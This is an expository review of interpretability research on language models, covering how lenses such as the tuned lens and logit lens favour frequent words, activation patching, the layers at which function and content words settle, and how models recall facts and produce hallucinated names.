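Frequent words can make a lens look good. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) kept only the largest 1% of the entries in a J-lens for GPT-2 small, which then appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. However, the trimmed lens produced only nine different top guesses across 60 prompts, and its leading guesses were generic filler, such as commas and spaces. The logit lens benefited from frequency too. Removing a constant term that favours frequent tokens worsened the median rank of the model's eventual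 prediction at the earliest layer from 43 to 910.

Gupta and colleagues (October 2025, revised March 2026) give several arguments that the tuned lens is not biased toward frequent words. In one, they averaged the probability of each token over many texts and found that the tuned lens matched the final layer, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers. The tuned lens therefore does not inflate the probability of frequent words on average.

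But a lens with no information about the text would pass the same test. In the table, its average probability for *the* is 50%, the same as the final layer's, although it ranks *the* first every time and the final layer does so only twice. Belrose and colleagues call a lens "unbiased" if its average probabilities equal the final layer's, so a lens can be unbiased without using any information from the text.

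They also point out that frequent words dominate only the early layers, although every layer's lens has the same training objective. If the objective caused the pattern, they argue, it would appear at all layers. This rules out a bias that is equally strong at every layer, but the effect of averaging would also fade in later layers, because their vectors contain more information and the lens relies less on the average.

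The paper's most direct test was to retrain the lens with the weight of *the* reduced 1,000-fold. In Pythia-6.9B, *the* was still the second most common top-ranked guess in early layers, so its frequency in the lens's training data can't be the only reason it ranks so high.

How much this counts against averaging depends on what the cut removed:

- If it removed most of the texts where the model's final prediction was *the*, the remaining texts would still give *the* some probability, because it is a plausible next word in so many places. In the example, almost only text 2 would remain, and *the* would come second with about 10%. Averaging could survive the test.
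- If it shrank the term for *the* in the KL sum for every text, a lens with no information would give *the* only about 0.1%. But a well-trained lens with plenty of information would rarely rank *the* first either, so the result would be puzzling on both accounts.

The test also changed the weight of only one token. A better control would be to train a lens on vectors shuffled between texts, so that they contained no information about the text being predicted, and compare its results with those of the real lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar baseline, with random representations, for other tools that read a model's internal states. The replies make a crude bias in the lens unlikely, but they don't show that the model itself favours frequent words in its early layers.

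### Activation patching

Activation patching changes the model's computation instead of only reading it. Researchers run the model on one text, save the vector at a chosen layer and position, and insert it at the same layer while the model processes a different text. The model's remaining layers then produce the output. If the output changes, the inserted vector influenced it.

Gupta and colleagues applied this to multiple-choice questions with answers from A to D and to sentiment questions about whether a text was positive or negative. They took the vector at the answer position of a sentiment question and inserted it while the model was answering a multiple-choice question.

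Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter after a patch in the early layers, since later layers could gather the options again from the rest of the prompt. When the patch was in later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". The layer where the answer changes is roughly where the vector at the answer position begins to determine which kind of answer the model gives.

They then compared this switch with the first layer at which all the tuned lens's top-ranked tokens were valid options. The two agreed well in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the change too late, because the invalid option "neutral" remained among the top-ranked tokens for sentiment questions and a lowercase letter sometimes took the place of a valid one for multiple-choice questions. Without the patching experiment, the lens's estimate for Llama3-8B would have seemed as reliable as the others.

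Patching gives stronger evidence than any lens reading because it tests cause and effect. Barez and colleagues stress that the logit lens and the tuned lens are both correlational, so they can show that information is recoverable from a layer but not that the model later uses it. Patching also uses no fitted map, so it can't produce frequent words by averaging.

Patching usually moves a whole vector, so it doesn't identify which part of the vector mattered. The result also depends on the chosen layer and position. If the output doesn't change, the model may have recovered the same information by another route.

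Changing one concept at a time makes the test more precise. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They replaced the vector's soccer component with an equally strong component for rugby, and the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

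Gupta and colleagues' patching experiments support using the tuned lens to tell when a model selects a type of answer, but they don't test the early guesses of frequent words that the lens shows. A direct test would replace the part of an early layer's vector that the lens decodes as *the* with the part for another frequent word, such as *of*. If the final prediction hardly ever changed, the model probably wasn't using the early guess.

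## Are function words settled in earlier layers than content words?

In several open models, function words become the top-ranked prediction many layers before content words do. Part of that lead arises because early layers rank frequent words first in almost any text, so it doesn't show that a model finishes computing *the* sooner than *1986*. When researchers compared words that were equally predictable at the final layer, the words that settled in later layers were slightly more often function words.

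### Names and other words in LLaMA-7B

The earliest evidence comes from a sentence about Wole Soyinka's Nobel Prize. Chuang and colleagues compared the next-word predictions of LLaMA-7B's even-numbered layers with those of its final layer. The divergence became very small from the middle layers onwards for *was*, *the*, *to* and *in*, and for words copied from the question, such as *Nobel Prize*. For the name and the year, it stayed high until close to the final layer.

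This sentence can't show whether grammar or copying makes a word easy, because all of its function words also appear in the question.

Chuang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in CoNLL-2003, a dataset of news text with the names marked. They gave LLaMA-7B the real text up to each token and recorded which of 16 earlier layers produced the prediction that differed most from the final layer's. Layer 0 is the starting vector, before any layer has run.

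| Layer most unlike the final one | Tokens in names | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.56% | 75.55% |
| 2–20 | 6.82% | 2.84% |
| 22–30 | 57.61% | 21.64% |

The prediction at layer 0 was the furthest from the final prediction for three quarters of ordinary tokens, but for only about a third of the tokens in names. If predictions moved steadily towards the final one, layer 0 would be the furthest for every token. For most name tokens, a layer near the top was further away than layer 0, so the prediction must have changed a lot in the last few layers.

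The comparison doesn't isolate function words, because the "other" tokens also include common nouns, verbs and years. CoNLL-2003 marks people, organisations, places and miscellaneous names, but not dates. The measure also doesn't record when a prediction settles. Divergence can't exceed 1 bit, so several layers may be close to the maximum, and a tiny difference then determines which one counts as the most different. Chuang and colleagues also point out that LLaMA didn't write the text, so it may have predicted an ordinary word where the journalist wrote a name.

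### Depth by part of speech

To measure parts of speech directly, Gupta and colleagues cut Wikipedia passages off at random points, used each of their four models to predict the next word, and classified that word with a tagging program. They collected 100,000 passages for each combination of model and part of speech, then used the tuned lens to find each predicted word's first-arrival layer.

In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners first became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 5 on average, while adjectives, verbs and nouns did so closer to layer 20. Prepositions and punctuation marks also reached the top rank much earlier than content words, and GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B showed the same order. An early exit at layer 10 was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or a punctuation mark.

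Gupta and colleagues explain the order by token frequency. The figures for Pythia-6.9B show how much the top-ranked tokens change between the first layer and the last:

| Top-ranked token | Share at layer 1 | Share at the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 10 most frequent | over 75% | about 33% |
| Outside the 1,000 most frequent | about 10% | about 40% |

Later layers change about 80% of the first layer's guesses when the guess is one of the ten most frequent tokens, and nearly all of them when it is outside the top hundred. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". Most determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks are frequent tokens, so they can already be in place at the guessing stage, while nouns and verbs are not settled until the refinement stage.

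The two studies used different lenses but found a difference in the same direction. This agreement matters because the logit lens, which Chuang and colleagues used, doesn't favour frequent words in early layers.

### The base-rate objection

A layer that always ranks *the* first is right whenever the next word is *the*, even if it has processed nothing. For example, a 32-layer model could rank *the* first in every text from layers 1 to 19, then compute its real prediction for every word at layer 20.

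| Final prediction | Top-ranked in layers 1–19 | Top-ranked in layers 20–32 | First-arrival layer | Settling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | *the* | *the* | 1 | 1 |
| *a* | *the* | *a* | 20 | 20 |
| *prize* | *the* | *prize* | 20 | 20 |

Suppose a model works out every word at layer 20 and guesses *the* at every earlier layer. If 80 of every 100 determiners are *the*, the final prediction for a determiner first appears as the top guess at an average layer of (80 × 1 + 20 × 20) / 100 = 4.8. For nouns, the average is 20. These averages are close to those Gupta and colleagues measured, even though this model works out determiners no earlier than nouns. An early exit at layer 10 would match the model's final prediction for 80% of the determiners and none of the nouns.

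Function words still settled earlier than content words when Gupta and colleagues recorded the last layer at which each word moved into first place, but this doesn't answer the base-rate objection. The settling layer for *the* in the table is also 1, because the top-ranked word never changes.

Real early layers do better than this imaginary model. If a layer always guessed *the*, determiners would settle early but prepositions would not, and in the real models both settle early. Later layers also keep 20% of Pythia's frequent first-layer guesses, which suggests that the first layer uses some of the text, though perhaps only the current word. That word can be enough to predict some function words, since *the* is a good guess after *of*.

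Gupta and colleagues' figures also give a rough idea of how much of the lead comes from these first guesses. In 100 predictions, Pythia's first layer guesses one of the ten most frequent tokens about 75 times and is right about 15 times. The final layer predicts one of them about 33 times. Nearly half of these frequent tokens (15 of 33) are therefore in first place from layer 1. Even if the other 18 all arrived as late as layer 20, the average would be:

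(15 × 1 + 18 × 20) / 33 = 11.4

Correct guesses at layer 1 could thus account for more than half of a 15-layer lead. This estimate is approximate because the ten tokens include punctuation marks and prepositions as well as determiners. The rest of the lead could come from real processing in the next layers or from more guessing. First arrival counts the earliest correct prediction, so each layer that predicts a different frequent word adds another chance of a correct guess.

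A fairer test starts from the early guess instead of the final word and measures how often that guess survives to the final layer. When the guess at layer 1 is a frequent word, it fails four times out of five, and rare words fail even more often. If the final word is *the*, it can already be ranked first at layer 1, but the layer 1 ranking doesn't show which of the many guesses of *the* will turn out to be right.

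The objection applies less to the divergence measure, which compares whole sets of probabilities. Suppose a layer gives *the* a probability of 6% in every text, and the final layer gives it 90% in one of them. The divergence for that text is at least 0.6 bits, even if *the* ranks first in both layers. The low values for function words in the Soyinka sentence therefore can't come from a constant guess, although they may come from copying.

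### Words of equal predictability

A better test would compare the layers at which equally predictable function and content words are settled. Riccio and Maturo (2026) came close to this in *The Depth of a Prediction*, a study of how long people take to read a word. They used ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and 81,957 words from eight collections of English text, giving 80 model-collection pairs.

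Their starting point is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the word that actually comes next. A word with a probability of 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits. Riccio and Maturo used the tuned lens to compute the surprisal sᵢ after every layer i, and summarised its course in one number, the resolution depth D:

D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|, where vᵢ = (i − ½) / L

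Here L is the number of layers and vᵢ is the position of step i as a fraction of the model's depth. D is close to 0 if the surprisal changes mainly in the first layers and close to 1 if it changes mainly in the last ones.

Words that were harder to predict tended to resolve later in 79 of the 80 pairs. Content words are harder to predict, so they would tend to look late unless they were compared with function words of similar difficulty. Riccio and Maturo sorted the words into ten groups by their final surprisal, and within each group compared the fifth of words that resolved latest with the fifth that resolved earliest. The late words were more often function words in 60 of the 80 pairs, and the median share of function words was 55% among late words and 50% among early ones. The late words were also more frequent in 65 pairs and shorter in 74.

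The reversal may seem to contradict Gupta and colleagues, but the two measures treat an early lead differently. In this invented example, a model has four layers and two words end with the same surprisal:

| Word | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent function word | 4 bits | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Rare content word | 16 bits | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.36 |

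The function word is at least as probable as the content word at every layer, and it would probably rank first at an earlier layer. Its D is still higher because D measures only where in the layers a word's probability changes, not how much it changes. Both results can be true if function words start closer to their final probability but don't reach it any sooner. The base-rate objection predicts the same combination.

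Among words of medium surprisal in one collection of news articles, the most common ones that GPT-2 XL resolved in later layers included *and*, *in*, *a*, *the*, *to* and *for*. The most common ones it resolved in earlier layers included *the*, *have*, *has*, *is* and *was*. Riccio and Maturo suggest that a word resolves late when it depends on the wider context rather than the nearby words, as with a conjunction or preposition at the start of a phrase. For example, a reader can't tell from *have* alone whether *to* will follow. The word *the* is in both lists, so the same function word can resolve early in one sentence and late in another.

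A difference of five percentage points is small, and Riccio and Maturo describe their analyses as exploratory. They also tracked the word in the text, whereas Gupta and colleagues tracked the word the model predicted. Both studies relied on ready-made tuned lenses, which the 2025 version of the original tuned-lens paper calls severely undertrained, so better lenses could change either result. Resolution depth still seems to be informative, because people took slightly longer to read late-resolving words than equally surprising early-resolving ones, and the effect disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers. The size of the effect varied a lot between collections.

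Equally predictable words can still differ in frequency. Frequency is hard to separate from word type because a small set of function words makes up a large share of all text, as Yang and colleagues found across languages. None of the studies discussed here compares common nouns such as *year* with less common prepositions such as *beneath*. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether a word is settled early because it is grammatical or because it is common.

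### Rare and frequent words in the same task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, varying word frequency while holding the task fixed. They gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten filler words and then the first five words again, so the correct continuation is the target. All the words in a prompt come from the same frequency band, and the four bands are matched for word length and capitalisation.

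For each band, a program searched for a circuit, a limited set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward networks that is enough to do the task. The program tested connections one at a time by feeding them values from a prompt without the repetition, and dropped those that barely affected the output. Repeated searches, including some on a fifth set of prompts that mixed the bands, produced 75 circuits.

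The circuits for rare words had more connections than those for frequent words. The differences in structure seem to come mostly from the search, which can find many sets of connections that do the same job, rather than from rare words needing extra processing. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the circuits on other frequency bands, connections that the program had found for only one band also improved performance on the rest. In the four larger models, a core of connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal representations were also interchangeable when swapped between bands.

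The method can detect real differences. The researchers trained small models to follow two rules: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In these models, the search found circuits that differed in what they did as well as in structure.

Copying thus seems to work much the same way for rare and frequent words, while copying and recall can depend on different components. The Soyinka sentence fits this pattern. *Nobel Prize* was as easy as *the* because the question contained it, and the year was hard even though LLaMA builds it from single digits, which are very common tokens.

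The experiment is limited as evidence about depth because it didn't record the layer at which the models predicted each word. The largest model also had only 1.4 billion parameters, and the main comparison left out the rarest words because too few met the matching rules. The test could also have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

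### When does a prediction begin to form?

Gupta and colleagues treat the first layers as the start of a prediction. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, place the start much later. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models and proposed four overlapping stages:

- **Detokenization:** the first layers combine neighbouring tokens that belong to the same word or name.
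- **Feature engineering:** the layers up to about the middle collect information that may be useful later, including stored facts.
- **Prediction ensembling:** from about halfway, many neurons together raise the probability of plausible next tokens.
- **Residual sharpening:** the last layers remove unsuitable candidates and adjust the model's confidence.

With the logit lens, Lad and colleagues saw very little movement towards the final prediction during the second stage. In a 32-layer model, that stage would include layer 5, where determiners are supposedly settled. Both accounts could be right, because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and Lad and colleagues averaged over all tokens, which they acknowledge may hide effects for particular kinds of token. Alternatively, the early *the* may be only the tuned lens's guess from the available information, and the model may start to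 form its prediction halfway through its layers for every kind of word.

Lad and colleagues' main experiment suggests a way to decide between these possibilities without a lens. They deleted single layers, or swapped two neighbouring ones, and found that the models usually kept 72–95% of their accuracy. Removing the first layer ruined their performance, but most middle layers could be removed with little harm. If a model has settled on a determiner by layer 5, deleting layer 15 should change its determiners much less often than its nouns. Lad and colleagues didn't report results by part of speech.

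Frequent words also remain strong candidates in the final predictions. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, gave five models with about seven or eight billion parameters 50,000 short passages from each of three sources and recorded each model's ten most probable next tokens for every passage. They call a token a hub if it appears among those ten for at least 100 passages. Every model had at least one hub that appeared for more than 10,000 passages. The top hubs were tokens such as *the*, *and*, *in*, the comma and the line break.

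Which tokens are hubs depends on the kind of text. For passages from Pile10k, a varied sample of Pythia's training data, how often a token was a candidate in Pythia's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in Pile10k, but only 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of books. The correlation with frequency was low early in Pythia's training and rose later, so the model learned to keep frequent words among its candidates because this improves its predictions.

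This gives some support to the idea that models guess frequent words, though in the final output as well as the first layers. The advantage of frequent words can be modest. When Pythia's top prediction for a Pile10k passage was a hub, it matched the real next token 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other predictions. Across all five models and three sources, the advantage ranged from 5 to 11 percentage points. A mismatch isn't necessarily a factual error.

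### Newer and larger models

Gupta and colleagues tested models dating from 2019 to 2024, all with at most eight billion parameters. More recent studies cover newer models but don't provide a full count by part of speech.

In the six models that Hu studied, the share of tokens that settled in the final quarter of layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six. These figures are hard to reconcile with a general rule that function words settle early. At most 15% of gpt-oss-20B's tokens settled before the final quarter, but the ten most frequent tokens make up nearly a quarter of Wikipedia. If the model's output resembles ordinary text, many of its most common words must settle late. The logit lens may make some tokens appear to settle later than they do, and the nine prompts covered only three topics.

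Chen and colleagues show the older pattern in a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, though only for one answer to a science question. Words like *and* and *is* came close to their final probabilities in relatively shallow layers, while the tokens after *+* and *=* did so only in deep ones. The answer, *13*, emerged in late layers at first and in earlier ones when the model repeated it, which again shows the effect of copying. The early function words don't necessarily conflict with Hu's result, because Chen and colleagues' measure doesn't require the top-ranked token to stay the same through the remaining layers.

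Another kind of model makes it possible to measure depth without a lens. A depth-recurrent transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, and it can stop for each token once further passes hardly change the representation. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports the average number of passes on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages:

| Kind of token | Average exit depth |
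|---|---|
| Spaces | 3.58 |
| Numerals | 3.81 |
| Punctuation marks | 4.16 |
| Words | 4.25 |

Spaces stopped first, as the depth explanation would suggest, but numerals stopped before punctuation marks. On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, numerals took the longest. The paper's explanation is that the stories contain simple arithmetic, which benefits from more computation, whereas many numerals on web pages are isolated and more computation doesn't help the model predict them. A token can therefore stop early either because it is easy to predict or because more computation wouldn't help. The experiment doesn't compare function words with content words because it groups both under "words".

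Late settling isn't necessarily a sign of error either. Chen and colleagues tested eight model configurations on four benchmarks of difficult mathematics and science questions. Answers with a larger share of late-settling tokens tended to be more accurate in 30 of the 32 comparisons. This suggests that, at least for problems that require reasoning, a prediction doesn't become less reliable simply because more layers contribute to it. Recalling a name or a date may be different, because extra computation can't supply a fact the model never learned.

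## How does a model recall a fact, and where does recall go wrong?

When a language model recalls a fact, its early and middle layers gather information about the subject, such as the Space Needle, and later layers move the relevant detail to the position where the answer goes. Recall can fail even when the model has learned the fact. The model tends to predict the first token of a name only in its late layers. Most mistakes seem to begin at that token, but the experiments so far don't show that needing more layers causes them.

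### Where the model looks up the subject

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for the place where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, looks up a fact. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right answer is *Seattle*:

1. The model processed the prompt normally, and the researchers saved the vector at every layer and position.
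2. They added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model could no longer tell what the sentence was about.
3. They repeated the noisy run but put back one saved vector, then let the remaining layers continue from there.

This method, called causal tracing, is a kind of activation patching. It measures how much one vector helps the model recover:

indirect effect = P(*Seattle* with noise and one vector restored) − P(*Seattle* with noise)

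Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. That vector is at the subject's last token, which for the Space Needle is *le* because the tokenizer splits *Needle* in two. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so this is the first one where the whole name is available.

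Most of the effect came from the feed-forward networks. Restoring their contributions at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues then froze the feed-forward networks at that position in their noisy state. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring one from higher up still did. The networks in between must therefore add something the answer depends on, which Meng and colleagues think is stored knowledge about the subject. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, a 28-layer model.

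If feed-forward networks store facts, changing their weights should change the model's answers. Meng and colleagues treat one weight matrix, W, as a memory. It turns a key k, which identifies the subject, into a value v, which encodes what the model has learned about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they compute a new value v′ and adjust the matrix:

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v′. The matrix C, which summarises the keys found in ordinary text, limits the disturbance to other memories. In a test on 10,000 facts, these edits raised the share of intended answers from 22.2% to 99.8%.

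A successful edit is weaker evidence of where a model stores a fact than it seems. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that researchers can change a fact by editing weights in layers other than those where causal tracing locates it. Tracing is also imprecise. Researchers often restore the feed-forward contributions of five or ten neighbouring layers together, so tracing can identify a region of the model but not a single layer that holds the fact.

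### How the detail reaches the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves from the subject of a prompt to the answer. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those the model completed correctly (here with *Apple*).

Recall begins with what Geva and colleagues call enrichment, in which feed-forward networks in the early layers add many details about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. When they decoded this vector for Iron Man with the logit lens, the top-ranked tokens included *Marvel*, *armor* and *Stark*. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-ranked tokens for a typical subject were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Cancelling the early feed-forward updates, ten layers at a time,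 reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

Meanwhile, attention carries the relation ("is owned by") to the last position in the prompt. To find out when this happens, Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to particular words across several consecutive layers. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35–45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject.

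Attention then extracts the relevant detail from the subject's vector. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the final answer was the top-ranked token in at least one attention layer's update. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting one detail from many.

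Geva and colleagues stress early layers and Meng and colleagues stress middle ones, but this is partly a difference in labeling, since the "middle" layer 15 of 48 is in the first third of the model. They disagree more about where facts are stored. Attention in each layer consists of parallel units called heads, and in 30.2% of GPT-2's extractions, a head's own parameters linked the subject to the answer. Some factual knowledge therefore seems to be stored in the attention heads as well as in the feed-forward networks.

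Predicting *of* after "Lagos was the capital" requires none of this, because the model doesn't have to look anything up about Lagos. The most plausible form of the depth explanation is that recalling a fact depends on a sequence of steps, and a failure at any step can make the answer wrong.

The model may have backups for some steps in this chain, though. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) traced facts through individual neurons. A neuron is one unit of a feed-forward network, and it adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active. Shone and Dunlap usually had to switch off many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Facts reached the output by several paths, and the neurons along these paths generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

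One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word *John* both when the model recalls the password cracker John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes a word that the two facts share, so saying that it stores either fact would be misleading. Such overlap rarely causes a conflict within one prompt. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

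They interpreted the neurons with the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy text positions distort the average used to compute this lens, and built a version that discards the worst positions. The finding that many neurons must be changed is more reliable, because it comes from changing the model rather than interpreting its neurons. If a model can recall a fact through several paths, the failure of one shouldn't matter much. It would be useful to know whether rarely stated facts have fewer paths, since that would link this mechanism to the frequency explanation.

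### The first token of a name

Gupta and colleagues measured how late factual answers arrive. They used MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts, and grouped the answers by their number of tokens. *New York City*, for example, has three. They then applied the tuned lens to the tokens that each model predicted correctly. These are the results for Pythia-6.9B (32 layers):

| Answer length | Token | Average first-arrival layer | Prompts with a correct prediction |
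|---|---|---|---|
| One token | only | about 15 | 1,397 |
| Three tokens | first | about 27 | 409 |
| Three tokens | second | about 20 | 846 |
| Three tokens | third | about 12 | 924 |

In a longer answer, the first token becomes the model's top prediction at a later layer than the tokens that follow it. Gupta and colleagues found the same order when they recorded the last layer at which each token rose to the top. The gap between short and long answers was smaller in Llama3-8B, where one-token answers became the top prediction near layer 20 and the first tokens of longer answers did so near layer 25.

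Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a long answer is harder to predict because the model must anticipate the tokens that will complete it. A simpler possibility is that the tuned lens favours common words in early layers, and one-token answers are probably more common words than the beginnings of longer ones. Later tokens can be predicted in early layers because the preceding tokens make them easy to guess. *York* is a good guess after *New* in almost any text, so predicting it requires little factual recall.

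The last column of the table shows that Pythia predicted 924 third tokens correctly but only 409 first tokens. The gap was wider for two-token answers, with 2,085 correct second tokens and 353 correct first ones. The counts probably come from the same pool of questions, with the beginning of the right answer already in the prompt when the model had to predict a later token. If so, the first token, which takes the most layers to predict, is also the one that models most often get wrong. Llama3-8B had a smaller gap (2,378 against 1,086).

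False answers show a similar contrast between first and later tokens, but in the model's uncertainty rather than in depth. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) tested whether the entropy, or spread, of a model's prediction could separate false tokens from the rest. They used answers from three Llama 2 models and a Mistral model in RAGTruth, the benchmark with human labels for document-based answers. The typical false passage was six to eight tokens long.

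The AUROC of entropy is the probability that a randomly chosen false token has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was close to 0.8 for the first token of a false passage, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. Once a model has written *Shakhtar*, it can continue with *Donetsk* with high confidence even if the footballer it is describing never played for that club. A per-token hallucination rate counts every token of the name as false, although the model may have been uncertain only about the first.

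The first token of a name, date or number is hard to predict even in a correct sentence, so part of the high score for first tokens may have nothing to do with falsehood. Snel and Oh compared false first tokens with correct tokens of every kind, including function words and the ends of names, and their check for position effects didn't match false names with correct ones. They also measured uncertainty only at the output, not across layers. Their result fits the MQuAKE pattern but doesn't show that late arrival causes first-token errors.

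### Failing to recall a known fact

The simplest reason for a wrong answer is that the model never learned the fact. But models also get some facts wrong that they can recall in other circumstances. For *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote up to four versions of each question, more than 30,000 prompts in all. They then selected facts that Llama2-7B-chat got right in one wording and wrong in another.

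The model could complete "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with *mathematics*. But when the prompt was "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", the model continued with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

Both prompts pass through the same 32 layers and concern the same fact, Barrow's profession, so neither the model's depth nor the fact's frequency in the training data can explain the failure alone. Either could still contribute, since one wording may take more layers to process, or the training data may seldom express the fact in that form.

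Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer ever surfaced inside the model. For each type of fact, they looked for the intermediate layer at which the answer's first token most often ranked first or in the top five, then averaged over the types:

| | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, when the model gave it | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Correct answer, when the model gave a wrong one | 31.3% | 56.7% |

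In most failures, the correct answer never became the leading candidate, so the model probably didn't extract it. In others, it rose around layer 20, but a wrong answer then overtook it. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of these reversals to the feed-forward networks near the end of the model, which lowered the correct answer's score and raised the wrong one's. So feed-forward networks seem to help recall in one part of the model and hinder it in another.

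### Why the wrong answer is plausible

When a model gets a question wrong and the right answer is a city, it usually names another city. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) explains this with "relation heads", attention heads that respond to the relation and much less to the subject. After "is in the city of", they promote cities in general. The paper classes a head as a relation head if, on average, the relation's tokens contribute more than ten times as much to the head's effect on the output as the subject's tokens do.

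Since every layer adds to the same stream, support from the relation and support from the subject add up. In this invented example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the last column shows the result if the model fails to retrieve anything about the Space Needle:

| Candidate | Score from relation | Score from subject | Probability with both | Probability with relation only |
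|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seattle* | 2 | 4 | 90.9% | 25.9% |
| *London* | 3 | 0 | 4.5% | 70.5% |
| *tower* | 0 | 3 | 4.5% | 3.5% |

Without the subject's contribution, the model outputs the city that the relation favours most, which is false but fits the sentence. This would happen whether the model had never learned where the Space Needle is or had learned it but failed to extract it. We can't tell which occurred from the answer alone.

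Patching the strongest relation heads didn't reduce performance on average, which supports the idea that these heads barely depend on the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* also reports preliminary results suggesting that this independence is weaker in larger models, so the simple division in the table may describe small models better than large ones.

### Familiar names and "I don't know"

A chatbot can avoid a false answer by declining to answer, but this safeguard can also fail. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a circuit in Claude that makes it decline questions by default. When Claude recognises a name, features (patterns of activity) that represent the known person or thing inhibit this circuit. Claude therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise.

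The researchers tested this by artificially activating the features for a known answer, and Claude then answered that Batkin played chess. The same error can arise without intervention if Claude recognises a name but has learned little else about the person. The familiar name switches off the refusal, and the model then generates an answer without the detail it needs.

A name can be familiar to the model even when a particular fact about that person, such as a birthday, is rare in the training data. A completely unknown name may lead to fewer errors, because the model's default refusal to answer stays active.

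Anthropic cautions that its tools can produce artefacts that don't reflect what happens in the model. Analysing even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours, so researchers have examined few cases in this detail. The intervention shows that these features can cause an invented answer, but not how many of Claude's ordinary errors have this cause.

### Do answers that need more layers fail more often?

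The MQuAKE counts suggest that late arrival might contribute to errors, because first tokens arrive latest and models get them wrong most often. But first tokens also have more plausible alternatives than the tokens after them, which could explain both the late arrival and the errors.

Wrong answers don't follow the depth pattern closely. Gupta and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 to find incorrect answers that still named a specific fact and to mark where each answer ended. First tokens again took more layers than the tokens after them. But wrong answers of several tokens didn't take more layers on average than one-token wrong answers, although correct answers had shown that difference. They suggest that producing the start of a wrong name takes less work than recalling the right one.

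The main MQuAKE figures also include only correct answers. If a fact needed more processing than the model's layers could provide, the model would get it wrong and the fact would be left out of the average. The average of 27 layers for correct first tokens therefore can't show how close the model came to recalling the facts it got wrong.

Jiang and colleagues compared the layers where right and wrong answers appear, but the two methods they used to read those layers gave opposite orders. With the tuned lens, correct answers mostly appeared around layer 20 and wrong ones earlier, sometimes in the first layer. With the logit lens, wrong answers appeared only in the last two layers.

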